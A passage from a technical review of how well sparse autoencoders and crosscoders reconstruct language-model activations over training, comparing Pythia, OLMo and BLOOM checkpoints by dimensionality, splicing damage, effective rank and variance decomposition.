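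Before the turning point, the network seems to learn mainly simple statistics of text. Its predictions quickly approach the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens, and its loss approaches the lowest value possible using those frequencies alone. Ge and colleagues interpret what follows as a transition from "statistical learning" to "feature learning". They measured the timing directly, but inferred from it that one process gives way to the other.

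They also measured how evenly the latents fill the space of activations. If $d_i$ is a latent's direction at one checkpoint and $\hat{d}_i$ is the same direction scaled to length one, the latent's dimensionality is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{d}_i \cdot d_j)^2},$$

where the sum includes the latent itself. A latent perpendicular to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. Three latents of equal length in a plane, 120° apart, have $1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = 2/3$ each, which adds up to 2, the number of dimensions in the plane. Two latents 45° apart also have 2/3 each, but their total is only 1.33, because they cover the plane unevenly. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions.

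In both models, this total fell at first and then rose around the turning point. For the largest Pythia-160M crosscoder, with 98,304 latents, the total ended at about 70% of the available dimensions (roughly 540 of 768). Ge and colleagues suggest that the network compresses its initial features to make room for new ones. The total was lower for Pythia-6.9B, probably because that crosscoder had only 32,768 latents for a much larger space.

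Total dimensionality depends only on the decoder's directions, so its rise does not imply that the reconstruction error shrank. A dictionary could fill the space evenly and still reconstruct the activations badly. The fall and rise may also partly reflect how the crosscoder divides its latents between early and late checkpoints.

The timing appears robust. Ge and colleagues found the same turning point in two other training runs of Pythia-160M, with a different text dataset, and with half as many checkpoints. It also appeared in a replication of GPT-2, although the latents from initialization peaked later there. In that model, the vectors that encode a token's position were very long at the start of training and dominated the activations. Ge and colleagues rescale every checkpoint's activations to the same average length, so everything else in those early activations looked small. An SAE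 could probably score well on such a checkpoint by using one latent for each position, without describing anything about the text.

### Damage to predictions over training

Bayazit and colleagues measured splicing damage instead. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on the middle layers of three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B. The table gives results for crosscoders that each covered three checkpoints, averaged over three training runs. The cross-entropy increases are in nats and listed in checkpoint order.

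| Model | Training tokens at each checkpoint | L0 | Cross-entropy increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 1, 4 and 286 billion | 215 | 0.03, 0.16, 0.54 |
| OLMo-1B | 4, 33 and 3,048 billion | 225 | 0.12, 0.18, 0.43 |
| BLOOM-1B | 6, 55 and 341 billion | 118 | 0.13, 0.20, 0.22 |

In Pythia-1B, replacing the activations with their reconstruction reduced the typical probability of the correct token by 3% at the first checkpoint and by 42% at the last. The loss increases at the final Pythia and OLMo checkpoints are well above 0.2 nats, although Bayazit and colleagues describe the increases as small and mostly below that level.

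They also trained crosscoders on pairs of checkpoints, which shows how much a score depends on the other checkpoints in the crosscoder. Pythia's scores were fairly stable, with an increase of 0.03 to 0.07 nats at 1 billion tokens, 0.15 to 0.18 at 4 billion and 0.48 to 0.54 at 286 billion. BLOOM's were less stable. Its checkpoint at 55 billion tokens had an increase of 0.18, 0.20 or 0.29 depending on which other checkpoints shared its crosscoder, a spread larger than the whole rise in the table. The evidence that damage grows is therefore strong for Pythia, fairly good for OLMo and weak for BLOOM.

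### Does a weaker network have less to lose?

Bayazit and colleagues attribute the smaller increases at early checkpoints to those checkpoints' high original loss. This is clearly at least partly right, since an untrained network has almost no predictive performance to lose. But their results table does not include the original losses, so only a rough test is possible.

Suppose the damage were a fixed fraction of the gap between the network's loss and the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. For illustration, let that predictor's loss be 7.5 nats. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *Features have life history. And we should care* that Pythia-160M's loss was above 5 nats at step 1,000 and about 2.9 at the end of training. If it was only slightly above 5 at step 1,000, the gap grew from about 2.5 to 4.6 nats, so the damage would have nearly doubled.

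In Pythia-1B, the cross-entropy increase more than tripled between 4 billion tokens (about step 2,000) and 286 billion. The network had already improved by step 2,000, so the gap should have grown by even less after that. To explain the 18-fold rise since 1 billion tokens, the early network's gap would have to be only about 0.26 nats, which would mean it predicted barely better than token frequencies do. These estimates use losses from a smaller model and an assumed baseline, so they are approximate. Still, the early network's smaller gap probably explains only part of the growth.

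The explanation doesn't fully fit the other models either. OLMo's accuracy on a grammar benchmark had mostly levelled off by 33 billion tokens, but the damage more than doubled after that. BLOOM's accuracy levelled off after 55 billion tokens, and the damage hardly changed. BLOOM also had about half as many active latents as the others, which should have made its reconstructions worse.

The late checkpoints would look even worse if we measured the damage in effective compute. Under the illustrative power law used earlier, an increase in loss from 5.00 to 5.03 nats is equivalent to keeping 89% of the compute, while an increase from 2.50 to 3.04 nats is equivalent to keeping 2%.

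There are at least three other possible causes:

- The network may have acquired more features than the dictionary could hold. Only 19 of the 16,384 latents in Pythia's three-checkpoint crosscoder never activated, so it had little unused capacity.
- Activations may have become shorter. In Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues found that the average length at layer 8 fell from 53 at step 10,000 to 25 at the end. Unless the researchers rescale the activations, an L1 penalty shrinks shorter ones by a larger fraction.
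- Later layers may have become more sensitive to the same errors.

Measuring explained variance at each checkpoint would help to separate these explanations, because shrinkage and too small a dictionary both increase the error itself, while greater sensitivity to error does not. Bayazit and colleagues' table does not include explained variance.

### Why the two measures can move in opposite directions

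In an earlier example, a strong new direction halved the unexplained share of variance, from 20% to 10%, without changing the error. If later layers meanwhile become five times as sensitive to that error, and the error is small, the KL divergence from splicing rises about fivefold even though the unexplained share falls.

Real networks do concentrate their variance in this way. Stecher and colleagues measured the effective rank of the residual stream, which is

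$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the variance along principal component $i$. Like the participation ratio, it is lower when fewer directions hold most of the variance.

| Layer | Step 10,000 | Step 40,000 | Step 80,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 5 | 220 | 59 | 47 | 55 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 276 | 98 | 78 | 78 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 11 | 160 | 22 | 11 | 6 |
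| Pythia-410M, layer 23 | 319 | 174 | 152 | 181 |

All four layers ended with a lower effective rank than at step 10,000, and in Pythia-410M's layer 11 it fell to 6 out of 1,024 dimensions. A lower effective rank makes high explained variance easier to reach, whether or not the decoder captures more of what the network uses.

These measurements do not cover earlier training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports that representations in Pythia models (up to 12 billion parameters) and OLMo models (up to 7 billion) collapse rapidly at the start of training, then expand substantially in effective dimensionality, then compress while preserving variance along the dominant directions. If decoders score better when variance is concentrated, explained variance should be high during the collapse, lower during the expansion and higher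 again during the compression. The range of scores that Ge and colleagues found is compatible with this, but the connection is an inference because the effective rank and the scores come from different studies.

The evidence for growing sensitivity is more indirect. Stecher and colleagues identified 51 latents in Pythia-160M that persisted through most of training. Removing all of them at once generally raised the loss more at later checkpoints, by 0.90 nats at the end of training. This may be because later layers came to depend more on what these latents represent, but the latents may also have accounted for more of the activation.

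### A late failure at one layer

A decoder can also fail abruptly at a late checkpoint while the network keeps improving. Stecher and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents at seven checkpoints. In the last layer of Pythia-160M (layer 11), the number of latents active on at least 0.5% of tokens fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000. Over the same interval, the effective rank fell from 84 to 28, and it reached 13 by the end. The average activation became longer at this layer but shorter at the others they measured. The network's loss fell steadily throughout.

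At the end of training, replacing the layer's output with this SAE's reconstruction raised the loss more than replacing it with its mean, giving a loss recovered of −33%. Loss recovered was +33% at the last layer of Pythia-410M and +58% at its layer 11, even though layer 11 had an effective rank of only 6. A low effective rank therefore doesn't by itself prevent a useful reconstruction.

Stecher and colleagues argue that 32 active latents cannot cover a nearly even distribution in 13 dimensions. This is doubtful, because the trivial dictionary described earlier, with two opposite latents per dimension, would reconstruct such activations exactly with at most 13 active. A failure of SAE training seems at least as likely. The latents still in use pointed mostly outside the subspace that held 84% of the variance, and the SAEs were trained on very little data, at most about 256,000 tokens each.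 Ten times as much training raised the loss recovered to about 1% and left 38 latents in use. This is evidence against a simple shortage of data, but even the longer training used only 1.28 million tokens, compared with hundreds of millions in other studies.

This failure suggests that a drop in a decoder's score doesn't necessarily mean a sparse code can describe less of the network. The activations changed between steps 80,000 and 120,000, but a better-trained SAE might have adapted.

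### What the variance consists of

A decoder's score also depends on what kind of information the activations contain, and this changes considerably during training. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured the change without training any decoders. The method groups activations near the end of the network by the token that comes next in the text, then sorts those tokens into ten categories by the similarity of their average activations. Let $\bar{x}$ be the overall mean, $\mu_c$ the mean activation before token $c$, and $m_k$ the mean for category $k$. The total variation then splits exactly into

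$$\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2 = \underbrace{\sum_k N_k \lVert m_k - \bar{x} \rVert^2}_{\text{between categories}} + \underbrace{\sum_c n_c \lVert \mu_c - m_{k(c)} \rVert^2}_{\text{tokens within a category}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \mu_{c(t)} \rVert^2}_{\text{context}},$$

where $N_k$ and $n_c$ count the activations in each group, $k(c)$ is the category of token $c$, and $c(t)$ is the token that follows activation $t$. The context term is the variation among activations that precede the same token.

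In the Pythia models, differences between categories made up about 3% of the variance until step 16. Their share rose sharply between steps 32 and 64, peaked at 15% to 21% within the first 512 steps, and fell to about 6% between steps 4,000 and 32,000. It then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes, rising in Pythia-160M, for example, from 6.5% at step 4,000 to 11.4% at the end of training. The context share moved the other way, dropping to about two thirds when the category share peaked and later rising above 83%.

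The share of variance between categories is the share that a dictionary with ten latents, one per category, would explain if it always activated the right one. This dictionary would explain up to a fifth of the variance a few hundred steps into training, but only about 6% several thousand steps later. This suggests that activations become harder to describe coarsely after the first thousand steps. It is less clear whether they also become harder for a large sparse dictionary to explain, because the variation due to context may itself consist of sparse features.

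The "context" term can also include variation that has little to do with context in the ordinary sense. A massive activation on the first token of a passage is nearly the same whatever token follows, so this method would count it as variation among activations that precede the same token. In Pythia-160M, one direction still has 64% of the variance at the last layer, so massive activations could account for some of that model's context share. Repeating the measurement without the extreme tokens would show how much of the share they account for.

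Abrahao found a similar pattern in OLMo-2-1B, and the results met three of the four criteria fixed before the analysis. The share between categories rose from 0.2% at initialization to 20.1% after 1 billion tokens, fell to 8.3% after 21 billion, and recovered to 12.4% by 1.3 trillion. Grouping tokens by part of speech instead of by similarity gave the same result, so the pattern does not depend on how the analysis formed the categories.

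#### Checkpoints that were all the same

An earlier version of Abrahao's analysis requested eight checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B by their version labels, but the download silently returned the final model every time. The only sign of the error was that the results didn't change over training. Abrahao excluded that model. For OLMo-2, Abrahao downloaded each checkpoint to a separate folder and compared fingerprints of the weights to confirm that all 14 differed.

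This mistake could make explained variance appear constant over training, so a study that reports no change should include such a check. Comparing the network's loss at each checkpoint would also catch the mistake, because a network early in training should predict much worse than the final one.

### What the error contains at each checkpoint

None of these studies divides the error into linear and nonlinear parts at successive checkpoints, or compares splicing damage with the damage from noise of the same size. So they don't directly show whether the growing damage in Pythia and OLMo comes from missing features, dense structure or greater sensitivity to errors in general. The appearance of new latents after step 1,000 makes missing features a plausible cause. But the latents a decoder learns are not a sample of the features it misses, and a network could acquire features and dense structure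 at the same time.

The range of models is also narrow. The splicing results are for models with about 1 billion parameters, and the largest model whose explained variance was measured across many checkpoints has 6.9 billion. Much of the evidence comes from Pythia models, which were trained on about 300 billion tokens, far fewer than many later models of similar size. The trends may not continue with longer training. In OLMo-2-1B, for example, the share of variance between categories fell again after 1.3 trillion tokens, from 12.4% to 10.8% by 4 trillion.
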